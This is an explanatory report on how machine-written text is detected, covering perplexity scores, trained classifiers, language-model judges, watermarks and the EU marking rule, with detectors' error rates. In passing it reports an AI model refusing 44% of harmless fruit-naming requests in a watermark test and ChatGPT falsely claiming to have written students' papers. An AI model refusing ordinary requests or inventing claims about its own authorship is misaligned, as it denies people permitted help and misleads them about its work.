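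Formulaic writing raises a similar problem. Anyone who has written "1, 2, 3" will probably continue with "4, 5, 6", and a standard contract clause leaves its author almost as little choice. Dividing by the expected surprise corrects for some of this, but where nearly every word is forced, a person and a machine will write the same thing and no score can separate them. There is little direct evidence on formulaic genres. DetectGPT did worse on Wikipedia paragraphs than on stories, with an average AUROC of 0.92 against 0.97, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

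Simple vocabulary can also mislead a detector. Common words in short, regular sentences lower a text's perplexity even when a person wrote it, which is a particular concern for people writing in a second language.

Detectors are unreliable on short passages because a few tokens are too little evidence to outweigh random variation. In the four-token example, a writer who always picked the most likely token would gain 0.45 at each position. Over $n$ positions, the total gain grows in proportion to $n$ but the standard deviation only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so the Fast-DetectGPT score is about $0.75\sqrt{n}$, or 3 after 16 tokens and 7.5 after 100. Real writers pick the most likely token far less consistently, so the difference takes more tokens to emerge. When Bao and colleagues cut stories to various lengths, Fast-DetectGPT became steadily more accurate as the passages got longer.

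### Machine text that looks surprising

A higher sampling temperature makes machine text harder for these detectors to recognise. If Fast-DetectGPT uses the same model to supply alternatives and to score them, and that model also wrote the text at temperature 1, every token was a random draw from the list. The average score is then zero, and the detector works only if human text scores below zero. Above temperature 1, improbable tokens come up more often than the probabilities in the formula imply, so the average score of machine text also falls below zero.

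High temperatures also spoil the prose, which limits their use for evading detection, but other settings affect detection too. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) covers 37 combinations of settings and reports that modest changes could defeat leading detectors. Changing only the repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words, ruined a near-perfect AUROC.

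Detectors must also work when the model that wrote a text is unknown. Mitchell and colleagues tested DetectGPT with every pairing of three models, one to write the text and one to score it, and it did best when the same model did both. Fast-DetectGPT was less affected by a mismatch. On text from five open models, its average AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.968 when a different model scored the text, while DetectGPT's fell from 0.955 to 0.874.

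One remedy is to adjust the scoring model so that it behaves more like the model suspected of writing the text. With the method in *kNNProxy* (2026), Binoculars reached an average AUROC of 0.990 on text from four older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. With a rival adjustment method it reached 0.866, well below its score without adjustment. Another obstacle is that closed models don't provide their full lists of probabilities. *Glimpse* (2024) proposes estimating the missing part.

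Detectors that look for low perplexity may miss text from a model that generates it in an unusual way. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) examines LLaDA, a diffusion model, which fills in tokens across a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing from left to right. When LLaDA rephrased human texts, its versions had an average perplexity of 44.6, close to the originals' 43.0, while Llama's versions averaged 18.4. But when LLaDA wrote abstracts from scratch, they averaged only 17.3, lower than Llama's 25.3, so diffusion doesn't reliably hide text from these detectors.

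Commercial detectors usually mistake base-model text for human writing, as Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, but predictability scores can still detect it. The open models in the 2023 tests, such as GPT-2 and GPT-J, were base models, and DetectGPT detected their output well when it could score each text with the model that had written it.

In languages that Falcon handles badly, Binoculars rarely flagged human text but missed much of the machine text. It also gave strings of random tokens an average score of 1.35, higher than the human average of about 1. A high score therefore means only that a similar model would be unlikely to write the text.

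### Results from 2026

In March 2026, Baidya and colleagues published a comparison of several kinds of detector. They used two collections of answers to questions, one written by people and ChatGPT and the other by people and Mistral-7B, a small open model. Machine answers tend to be longer, so the researchers matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its length. The table gives the AUROC of some of the detectors on unaltered text. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort texts into human and machine, and the style-based detector learned from more than 60 measurements of each text.

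| Detector | ChatGPT answers | Mistral answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, smallest GPT-2 | 0.910 | 0.907 |
| Perplexity, largest GPT-2 | 0.892 | 0.931 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge | 0.847 | 0.909 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the same collection | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the other collection | 0.966 | 0.974 |
| Style-based, trained on the same collection | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Style-based, trained on the other collection | 0.904 | 0.863 |

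Perplexity performed fairly well for a method that needs no training, and using a larger scoring model made little difference. But even with the best threshold for each test, it misclassified between 11% and 18% of the answers. RoBERTa outperformed it on both familiar and unfamiliar material, while the style-based detector did so only on the collection it was trained on.

The study also tried subtracting a text's log-probability under a small model from its log-probability under a large one, which gave an AUROC of 0.50 on ChatGPT's answers and 0.69 on Mistral's. This suggests that adding a second model helps little unless the detector also estimates how much surprise to expect. Hans and colleagues got competitive results from Binoculars even with the same Falcon model in both roles.

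The benchmark did not include DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars. Their results in other recent tests range from excellent to poor. In *DetectZoo* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC is 0.67 on one dataset and 0.99 on another. For GPT-4o's stories alone, its score is 0.83 in one collection and 0.99 in another, so the result depends heavily on how researchers prompted the model and prepared the texts. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) reports a similar range for directly prompted text, from 0.75 to 0.98 for Fast-DetectGPT and from 0.74 to 0.99 for Binoculars. The two usually scored within about 0.01 of each other, as expected, since Fast-DetectGPT subtracts the expected surprise and Binoculars divides by it.

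The methods can still perform well at strict thresholds. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) report in *Humanized but Still True?* that, on the matched texts of Perrone and Romano, the methods caught 91% to 94% of directly generated text at a false-positive rate of 1%, but far less of the human text that a model had rewritten. The test used only open models with at most nine billion parameters, so it can't show how well the detectors would work on the leading chatbots of late 2026.

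Thresholds set for one generation of models may also fail on the next. Wang and colleagues abandoned the official Binoculars threshold because it flagged almost none of the machine text in their development data, which included humanized text. The ageing scoring models are easy to replace, but each new pair needs a new threshold. *SPADE* (2026) runs both methods with Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 as well as Falcon.

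Researchers are still devising variants. *SPADE* describes a detector that scores a text at a high and a low temperature and uses the difference. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) shuffles the text and measures how much its perplexity rises, having found that shuffling generally disrupts machine text more than human text. It reports a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about a fifth of Binoculars' rate and a seventeenth of Fast-DetectGPT's. Those ratios depend on the threshold set for each detector, so they don't by themselves show that the new method is more accurate.

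Some commercial detectors have changed their approach. GPTZero's early version relied on perplexity, but *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the current version as a neural network trained on large collections of human and machine text.

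## Detectors trained on labelled examples

A trained classifier learns its rule from thousands or millions of texts labelled "human" or "machine", whereas a perplexity detector applies a rule that its designers worked out in advance. The classifier can use any regularity that separates the two groups, including ones nobody has noticed, which probably helps explain why the trained network in Baidya and colleagues' comparison did better than perplexity. But a classifier's mistakes depend on its training examples, which most companies keep secret.

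### How a classifier learns

Developers first need texts they can be sure people wrote, so they mostly use material from before ChatGPT's release. They then have language models write counterparts to these texts, and label each text $y=0$ for human or $y=1$ for machine.

The classifier usually starts as a language model that has already learned from a great deal of text. Developers replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score $p$ between 0 and 1. They then fine-tune the network, which means adjusting it step by step to reduce a penalty on the labelled texts:

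$$L=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

A human text that scores 0.001 gets almost no penalty, while one that scores 0.9 gets a penalty of 2.3. The correction to the network's output is proportional to the gap between the score $p$ and the label $y$, so the correction for the second text is 900 times as large. Finally, developers set the threshold using human texts that the classifier hasn't seen.

A neural network that reads raw text learns from the labelled examples which features to use. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" is 27 times as frequent in machine-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times. The network can learn to use both words, but it can also learn any accidental difference between the two sets of examples.

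### Pangram's search for its own false positives

To train the first versions of Pangram, Emi and Spero gathered about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, more than half of them reviews, and set aside four million for testing (*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, 2024).

To keep the classifier from learning differences in subject or length, the researchers paired human texts with machine-written counterparts called "synthetic mirrors". For a review, they asked a language model to review the same business, with the same star rating and at the same length. For a student essay, they asked the model to suggest a title and then write a new essay with that title. Some prompts also included the original's opening sentences so that the model would continue in a similar style. The researchers removed phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay", which would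 have let the classifier identify machine-written text without learning anything about prose.

Adding more pairs stopped improving accuracy at about 40,000 texts per genre, and accuracy did not get above 98% even with 100,000. Emi and Spero think this is because, after a few examples, the classifier gets nearly all texts right with a confident score, and such texts barely change the network.

They therefore used the classifier to find harder ones, a technique called hard negative mining ("negative" here means human-written):

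1. Train a classifier on about 360,000 texts.
2. Run it on the whole training pool of human documents and collect those it wrongly flags.
3. Sample up to 10,000 of these per genre and have language models write a mirror of each.
4. Add the human texts and their mirrors to the training set, and retrain.
5. Repeat until the new classifier is no better than the last one.

The size of the pool matters because the first classifier rarely mistook human text for machine text. It wrongly flagged 0.85% of human book texts. At that rate, a random sample of 20,000 would contain about 170 false positives, and the full seven million about 60,000. Retraining on these false positives focuses the classifier on the human prose that most resembles machine prose.

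If the researchers had returned only the human texts to the training set, without their machine-written mirrors, the classifier could have learned that bland hotel reviews are always human and would have missed the machine-written ones. Training on both versions of a review forces it to find a difference between them.

On the held-out test texts, the false-positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. Those texts came from the same sources as the training pool, so they are a poor guide to unfamiliar writing. Email is a better test because Emi and Spero had kept it out of training. The false-positive rate on email fell from 6.60% to either 0.00% or 0.8% (the report gives both figures). Emi and Spero don't show how many more machine texts the classifier missed after the change. The finished detector caught over 97% of the text from every model in their benchmark, but at a threshold that allowed 1%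 false positives.

Later versions do more to avoid false accusations. In *Pangram 3.1*, Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) weighted the two kinds of error during training and calibrated the detector so that a false positive would be five times less likely than a false negative. They also shift the final scores towards "human".

### Mixed verdicts and segment scores

Thai and colleagues trained their detector, EditLens, to predict a number instead of a yes-or-no label. It learns from human texts that a language model has edited, and the number is the distance between the original and the edited version. EditLens is given only the edited version, so it has to estimate from the wording how much the model changed. One round of machine editing raised the average score of human texts by 0.38 but lowered that of machine texts by 0.05, so the detector doesn't simply respond to editing.

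The most accurate version estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of four bands of editing, then averages the bands' values, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the values are 0 (untouched), 1/3, 2/3 and 1 (fully machine-written). A text scores 0.5 if the two middle bands each have a 50% probability, but also if the lowest and highest bands do. So a middling score can come from mixed authorship or from uncertainty.

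Pangram turns this kind of score into labels. Version 3.3 divides the scale at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 into human, lightly assisted, moderately assisted and machine-written text (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.3*). The labels cover more than their names suggest, since Emi and colleagues count translation as light assistance and may label a person's own text "fully AI-generated" if a model has rewritten it heavily.

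GPTZero can also label a text "mixed". According to *Leveraging Explainable AI for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), as of January 2025 it labelled a text a likely mix when its "AI text percentage" was between 40 and 88, and likely machine-written from 89 upwards. A small test in *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Educational Content* (2025) suggests that the "mixed" label partly reflected uncertainty. GPTZero correctly labelled all of the roughly 76 mixed texts, but it also labelled 56 wholly machine-written texts as mixed and only 3 as machine-written. It labelled 15 wholly human texts as mixed and 18 as human.

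The problem looks smaller in a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, which used the versions of Pangram and GPTZero available in June 2026. Neither detector labelled any of 495 human-written passages as mixed. Of 297 passages written entirely by language models imitating particular authors, Pangram labelled about 12 as mixed and GPTZero about 6.

Long documents need a further step, because a person may have written one part and a model another. Pangram 3.1 first scores overlapping windows of fixed size. Where a score is uncertain or neighbouring windows disagree, it scores smaller windows to find the boundary more exactly. It then converts the window scores into sentence scores and groups neighbouring sentences that score alike. Emi and colleagues put the limit of this method at about 75 words. If human and machine sentences alternate more closely than that, Pangram may label the whole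 stretch "AI-assisted".

Turnitin's *What is AI writing detection?* describes a similar approach. The software splits a student's paper into overlapping segments of about five to ten sentences, to judge each sentence in context, and gives every sentence a score between 0 and 1. The percentage in the final report covers only sentences in long-form prose. Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection* warns that the percentage and the highlighted passages may not match when a document also contains lists, tables or code.

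Segment scores are based on less evidence than a score for a whole document. *SnapJudge* found that the success of Pangram 4, released in July 2026, depended strongly on passage length in maths-heavy scientific writing. *MixDetect* estimates machine editing at a finer level, word by word.

### What the companies disclose

Pangram released a model card and a technical report with Pangram 4, which eesel AI's *Pangram 4* calls more disclosure than most of the industry offers. However, the model card for version 3.1 lists the kinds of text in the training data but not the collections, some of which Pangram licenses privately. It also doesn't name the language model the detector started from. Researchers can study the EditLens data, which Pangram has made public, but not the commercial product.

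A Turnitin white paper (2024) describes the general architecture and testing of the company's detector, including a second model that looks for machine-paraphrased text. Epoch AI summarises Originality.ai as a classifier trained on a large labelled collection of human and machine writing. The classifier has no "mixed" label. Epoch AI's summary omits who wrote the human examples and which models wrote the others, and an outsider would need to know both to predict where the detector will fail.

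Epoch AI describes even the 2026 version of GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness. That is consistent with GPTZero being a trained neural network only if the network takes such measures as inputs. In 2024, GPTZero's exported results omitted the probabilities behind its three labels, so Emi and Spero could not adjust its threshold when they compared it with other detectors.

Publishing everything about a detector would not fully explain its verdicts either. Masrour (2026) writes in *Pangram Space* that neural networks like Pangram's are often "black boxes", accurate but hard to explain.

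### New models, new genres and shortcuts

A classifier learns how particular models write, and companies keep releasing new models. In 2024, Emi and Spero predicted that Pangram would stay accurate as language models improved. In May 2026, Pangram acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human, and released version 3.3 partly to fix this. EditLens's combined score for separating human, edited and machine-written text also fell, from 0.904 to 0.850, when it was tested on text from a model absent from its training data.

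Detectors also do worse on unfamiliar genres. EditLens fell to 0.866 on emails, which it hadn't been trained on. Masrour and colleagues list instructions, bullet points, templated writing and dense equations as especially prone to false positives, and Turnitin doesn't claim to be reliable on poetry, scripts or code. Even a detector that ranks texts well within each genre may need a different threshold for each. In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested an older RoBERTa detector on a mixture that included online debates, news and restaurant reviews. It was 59.6% accurate with the best single threshold and 81.8% accurate with the best threshold for each genre. Both figures are optimistic because they chose the thresholds on the test texts themselves.

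A classifier can also score almost perfectly by learning something irrelevant. For example, human abstracts extracted from PDF files may have a break at the end of every printed line, while a chatbot returns each abstract as one unbroken paragraph. A classifier trained on these texts could tell them apart by counting line breaks. It would do well on test texts with the same flaw, but it would then flag any human-written text pasted in as an unbroken paragraph.

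Voznyuk and Grabovoy, cited by Wang and colleagues, showed that line breaks alone separate human from machine text in several scientific datasets. Such flaws can spread because researchers reuse each other's data. Six of the ten scientific datasets analysed in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) come from a single family, in which later releases reuse human texts from earlier ones.

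Pangram 3.1 ignores spacing and capital letters, which removes this shortcut. Other shortcuts are easy to create by accident. Epoch AI created one when it shortened GPT-5.5's overlong passages, because only those passages then ended in mid-thought. To remove it, Epoch AI also cut the last sentences from the other passages.

The age of the human texts is harder to correct for. If they all date from before 2022 and the machine texts are all newer, a classifier might treat recent topics or fashionable words as signs of machine writing. Mirrors help with topics, but not with changes in how people write. For example, Pangram's 2024 training pool contains no writing by people who have picked up "underscore" from chatbots since 2022.

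### What a score means

In EditLens and the Pangram 3 series, the score estimates how much a model contributed to the text, so 0.6 means moderate assistance. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that a machine wrote the text. Masrour and colleagues changed the scaling in version 3.3, so scores from earlier versions are on a different scale.

A simple human-or-machine classifier comes closer to giving a probability, but only for a mixture like the one it trained on. If half of its training texts were machine-written and its scores are accurate for such a mixture, the chance for a text from a group with base rate $b$ follows from

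$$\text{odds of machine authorship}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b}{1-b}$$

A score of 0.9 gives odds of 9 to 1 that a text is machine-written when half the texts are. If only 5% are, the odds fall to about 0.47 to 1, a 32% chance. Adjusting for the share of machine-written texts in this way fails if the developers have deliberately shifted the scores, as Pangram's developers have.

### Language models as judges

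*AI Has an Eye for AI*, by n8programs, recounts how some teachers in ChatGPT's early days asked the chatbot itself whether it had written their students' work, instead of using a trained detector. A professor at Texas A&M gave several students zeros because ChatGPT had claimed to have written their papers. An assistant professor at the University of San Francisco told colleagues to ask it "Did you write this?", then wrote a blog post about how many false positives this produced. A language model has no memory of the texts it has generated, so its answers were only guesses.

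In 2026, n8programs, a pseudonymous blogger, gave a range of models 50 human and 50 machine passages from the EditLens data and asked them to label each as human or machine in one word. GPT-4 was right 52% of the time, which is no better than chance. GPT-4.1 reached 71%, and the newest GPT and Claude models as of early 2026 scored above 90%. When n8programs first showed GPT-4 four human and four machine examples, its accuracy rose to 85%. The most likely reason that newer models don't need examples is that their training data contains far more chatbot prose.

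The passages came from models from 2025 or earlier, and a sample of 100 has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. On a larger set of passages that had fooled another model twice, GPT-5.5 was 86.8% accurate unaided and 96.2% accurate with eight examples of each kind. The best-performing set-up flagged 4.59% of the human passages as machine-written, which n8programs considers too many for practical use. n8programs recommends Pangram instead, and discloses that Pangram paid for the computing and that its chief executive suggested the research.

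Prompted models also need a suitable threshold. Wang and colleagues asked Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a set of options, who had produced each of several government texts. It separated human originals from machine rewrites with an AUROC of 0.943, but at a threshold of 0.5 it misclassified 24% of the originals as machine-written.

Su and colleagues built READER, a detector that explains its labels in writing. They had GPT-5 label texts and give reasons, and kept 19,684 examples with correct labels. They trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters to imitate these examples, then trained it further on 77,103 texts that had labels but no reasons. In this second stage, the model generated several answers for each text, and training reinforced the answers that did better than the rest.

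READER was 95.3% accurate on 9,600 test texts, more than 20 percentage points ahead of GPT-5.2 and other large models that were simply asked to identify machine-written text. This seems to conflict with the scores above 90% that n8programs found, but much of the machine text in READER's data came from older models such as OPT-30B and LLaMA-65B, whose prose may not resemble a modern chatbot's. READER was also trained on text from the same sources as the test texts.

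Su and colleagues report that READER's reasons generally support its verdicts. This makes a verdict easier to challenge, because a student can check whether the essay has the features listed. But the researchers selected GPT-5's explanations by whether the label was correct, and the practice texts contained no reasons. A convincing explanation may therefore have little to do with how the network reached its verdict.

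## Watermarks inserted when the text is generated

Watermarking needs the cooperation of the company running the language model, but it lets a tester calculate the false-positive rate instead of estimating it from sample texts. The company uses a secret key, in effect a very long number, to influence which token its software picks at each step. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text's tokens follow it. People who have never seen the key can match it only by luck, and a tester can calculate the probability of that, like the chance of 70 heads in 100 coin tosses.

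### Green and red tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the best-known scheme. It adds four steps to the writing of each token:

1. The software converts the preceding token into a number, using a rule that the company can keep secret.
2. That number starts a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same preceding token always produces the same split.
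3. The software adds a constant, $\delta$, to the model's score for every green token. This multiplies the token's probability, relative to the red ones, by $e^{\delta}$.
4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

With $\delta=2$, the multiplier is about 7.4. Suppose that "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and the only candidates, and that only "grey" is green. Its chance rises from 50% to 88%. After a different preceding word, "overcast" might be the green one, so the text as a whole doesn't favour either. If the model gives a red token a probability of 99%, the token still has a 93% chance after the adjustment, so the watermark seldom forces out the only sensible word. (A simpler version in the same paper banned red tokens altogether, which could have stopped a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".)

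The tester doesn't need the language model. Knowing the rule, the tester recreates the two lists at each position and counts the green tokens. If $g$ is the green share of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of $T$ tokens should contain about $gT$ green ones. The test measures how far the actual number, $G$, exceeds that, in standard deviations:

$$z=\frac{G-gT}{\sqrt{T\,g\,(1-g)}}$$

In a text of 200 tokens with $g=0.5$, the expected number of green tokens is 100 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{50}$, or 7.07. If 140 tokens are green, $z$ is about 5.7, which chance would produce in roughly one unmarked text in 100 million. A text of 50 tokens with the same proportion of green ones has 35 instead of the expected 25, so $z$ is only 2.8, which a few unmarked texts in every thousand would reach. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when $z$ exceeds 4, which gives a false-positive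 rate of about 3 in 100,000. A text that is 70% green needs just over 100 tokens to pass that threshold.

In a trial with a small open model, watermarked texts of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the test detected 98.4% of these texts. Most of the misses were texts in which the model had little choice of words, such as passages it had memorised.

### SynthID-Text

The green-list method raises the probabilities of some tokens, which changes what the model tends to write, and a stronger watermark changes it more. SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, picks each token by a tournament and can avoid this change on average.

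In the simplest tournament, the key and the preceding tokens determine a value of 0 or 1 for every word in the vocabulary. The software draws two candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities and keeps the one with the higher value, or picks one at random if they tie. Suppose again that "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely. If "grey" has the value 1 and "overcast" 0, "grey" wins unless both draws are "overcast", so its chance is 75%. If the values are the other way round, its chance is 25%, and if they are equal, 50%. Over many contexts, its chance averages 50%, the same as the model's original probability. Yet the winning word has the value 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% for a word chosen without the key. The full method runs several rounds, each with its own set of values, which gives the tester more values to add up for every token.

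Nature Asia's summary of the paper reports that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than existing watermarks across several models and needed very little extra computing. It has a "distorting" mode, which gives up some quality for a stronger signal, and a "non-distorting" mode, which Google tested on about 20 million answers in live Gemini conversations. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Google served a watermarked model to part of its traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Human raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side found no difference in quality either. Thumbs ratings are a crude measure, and an average over all conversations could hide a small loss on some kinds of task, but a change that readers could easily notice would probably have shown up.

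### When the calculated false-positive rate is wrong

The calculation assumes that each token of an unmarked text is green or not independently of the others, but real text repeats phrases. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a biography could contain dozens of green tokens because of that one chance assignment, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each pair of tokens only once.

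Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that this doesn't fully solve the problem. The usual guaranteed false-positive rate is an average over all the keys a company might have drawn, but a company draws one key and uses it on everything. If 90% of keys never flagged a human text and the other 10% flagged one in ten, the average rate would be 1%, but a company with one of the worse keys would have a rate of 10%. Some green-list keys have higher rates because they colour green many word pairs that are common in human writing.

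Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks on 12 collections of unmarked text, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. On the worst collection for each method, the actual rate exceeded 1.5% for 14.7% of green-list keys and 4.5% of keys for textGrain, OpenAI's watermark. The researchers had to rebuild textGrain from its technical report because the detector isn't public.

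SynthID-Text did worst, at least with the detector that Dao and colleagues think Google uses. That detector computes a learned score with no known distribution, so the tester has to set the threshold on a sample of unmarked text. A threshold set on web pages worked as intended on other pages from the same source. On Python code, however, all 1,000 keys flagged more than 1.5% of unmarked passages, and the average key flagged more than a third. Trained classifiers have the same weakness on unfamiliar genres. The problem comes from the detector, since a simpler SynthID test that averages the tournament values had only 5.1% of keys above 1.5% on the collection where it did worst. Google hasn't disclosed its exact set-up, so its real error rate may be lower.

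For the simpler tests, a stricter threshold can limit the share of keys with a high false-positive rate. If the threshold keeps a test's average false-positive rate over all keys at or below 0.0025%, at most 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, because a larger share would push the average over the limit. On texts of about 1,000 tokens, this threshold reduced the share of watermarked texts detected from 99.8% to 99.3% for the green-list method and from 97.8% to 93.4% for the simpler SynthID test. The loss is larger on short passages. This approach doesn't work for the learned score, because it requires a false-positive rate that holds for any text, and the learned score's rate has only been estimated from one sample.

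### Texts with a weak watermark, or none

All these methods work only where the model has a choice between words. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". In a tournament, nearly all the candidates would be that word, so the winner gives no information about the key. Facts, sums and much computer code therefore carry little watermark. An essay that the model only proofread also carries little, because the model chose only the corrections.

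Short texts also contain few choices. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests on psychology texts detected about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. OpenAI described the rates for mathematics as "substantially lower". The green-list test detected more 200-token texts at a far stricter threshold, but its watermark was allowed to distort the model's choices. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that OpenAI's method has an explicit budget for how much of the randomness in each choice the key may control. A smaller budget lets the model vary its answers more but makes the watermark harder to detect. Post-training may also make detection harder, because it narrows the range of words a model is likely to use.

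Rewriting weakens any detector's evidence, but for a watermark one can estimate the loss. In SynthID-Text and textGrain, each token's test value depends on that token and the four before it. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, the chance that all five are unchanged is $0.75^5$, or about 24%, so the watermark loses roughly three-quarters of its signal. This fits OpenAI's finding, reported by Rijo, that detection fell to 17% after 25% of the words changed. A watermark whose test values depend only on each token and the one before it would keep 56% of its signal, but Dao and colleagues found that such watermarks have more unlucky keys, which makes them more likely to flag the wrong person.

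People can also forge a watermark. Someone who sends a model enough requests may be able to work out which tokens it favours after which others, then write a text that tests as watermarked. Researchers call this watermark stealing. A public detector would help a forger, who could keep adjusting a text until the detector flagged it. An easier way to get a misleading result is to have the model translate a person's text. Anthropic confirms that a translation by Claude carries the full watermark, because Claude chose every word.

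Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the largest gap in watermarking. The software that picks the tokens normally adds the watermark, and whoever runs the model can use different software. One alternative, GaussMark, builds the mark into the model itself by adding random noise to some of its internal numbers, and uses the noise as the key. In tests by Dao and colleagues, it caught 99.4% of marked texts at the ordinary threshold and 89.4% at the strict one. However, the tester needs a copy of the model.

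Each company also has its own key, so a text that Google's test doesn't flag may have come from Anthropic, or from a company that doesn't watermark. A school could run every available test, but each one would add false positives, as in Nakajima and Mizuno's combined screen of 23 detectors.

### The EU's marking duty

Companies had few commercial reasons to mark generated text until the European Union required it. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. Students or journalists who use these systems don't have to add a mark themselves.

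The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, staggered the start of the requirement. It was published on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the two compliance dates, both of which have now passed. Systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older ones had until 2 December 2026.

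The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. On 10 June 2026 the Commission released a voluntary code of practice, which it describes as a set of practical steps for meeting the duty (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for proving compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). About 190 organisations have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). The code accepts watermarking as one way to mark text and commits signatories to provide a means of detection. It excludes text of fewer than 200 tokens, according to the United Nations University, which cites the code's glossary. That is about 150 words, a length at which OpenAI's detector still missed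 one in five psychology passages.

A separate rule in the same article concerns labels that readers can see. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, this rule generally covers only machine-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest, and does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore lawfully publish text that has an invisible watermark but no visible label.

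### Who watermarks text now

Google was the first large company to watermark generated text. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (May 2024) announced the text watermark, which Gemini uses. Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for Claude models released from 2 August 2026 and has since extended it to older ones. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, although six of the older models may not mark text reliably if the user changes the temperature or similar settings. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it had no reliable way to limit it to Europe.

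OpenAI has been more reluctant to watermark its text. In 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had had a watermark and a detector ready for about a year but was divided over releasing them. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text. If only one company watermarks, such users have a reason to switch to a competitor. A rule binding every provider in the European market partly removes that reason. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would add textGrain to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere it is off by default, but business customers using OpenAI's API can switch it on.

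Few people can run the tests. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case, and said publicly that it was holding back the detector because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Anthropic offers its detector as a private preview to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational organisations. Teachers and editors without access still have to judge a suspicious text by its style or use a commercial detector.

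Outsiders can't easily confirm that a watermark is present. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's without the key. He asked the model to copy a phrase ending in a string of digits and then name one of four fruits, expecting a watermark to favour particular fruits after particular digits. Ten versions of the test found nothing in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked. A redesigned test found the pattern in Fable but not in two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than for others, which made the result inconclusive under the plan Desyatirikov had set beforehand. An open model with no watermark also showed a pattern of about the same size. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic began watermarking the two comparison models and one of them developed the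 pattern without refusing any requests.

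## Error rates on text that is wholly human or wholly machine-written

OpenAI released its own detector in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, and withdrew it less than six months later because of its "low rate of accuracy". On a set of difficult English texts, the detector caught 26% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). The company also called it very unreliable on texts of fewer than 1,000 characters.

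Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues tested 14 tools between March and May 2023, including the one OpenAI later withdrew (*Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, 2023). Nine researchers each supplied six documents: one they wrote in English, one they wrote in another language and machine-translated, and four written by ChatGPT. They disguised two of the ChatGPT documents by hand or with a paraphrasing tool. None of the tools reached 80% overall accuracy, and only five exceeded 70%.

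Those totals understate how well the tools did on unaltered text, because a third of the documents were disguised machine text, which most tools missed. Another 27 documents were either written in English by a person or taken unaltered from ChatGPT. Turnitin, Check For AI and the GPT-2 Output Detector each classified 26 of these correctly, even with uncertain answers counted as wrong. Other tools did much worse. Content at Scale, for example, never flagged a document, so it made no false accusations but missed all the machine text. On average, the 14 tools missed about a fifth of the unaltered ChatGPT documents.

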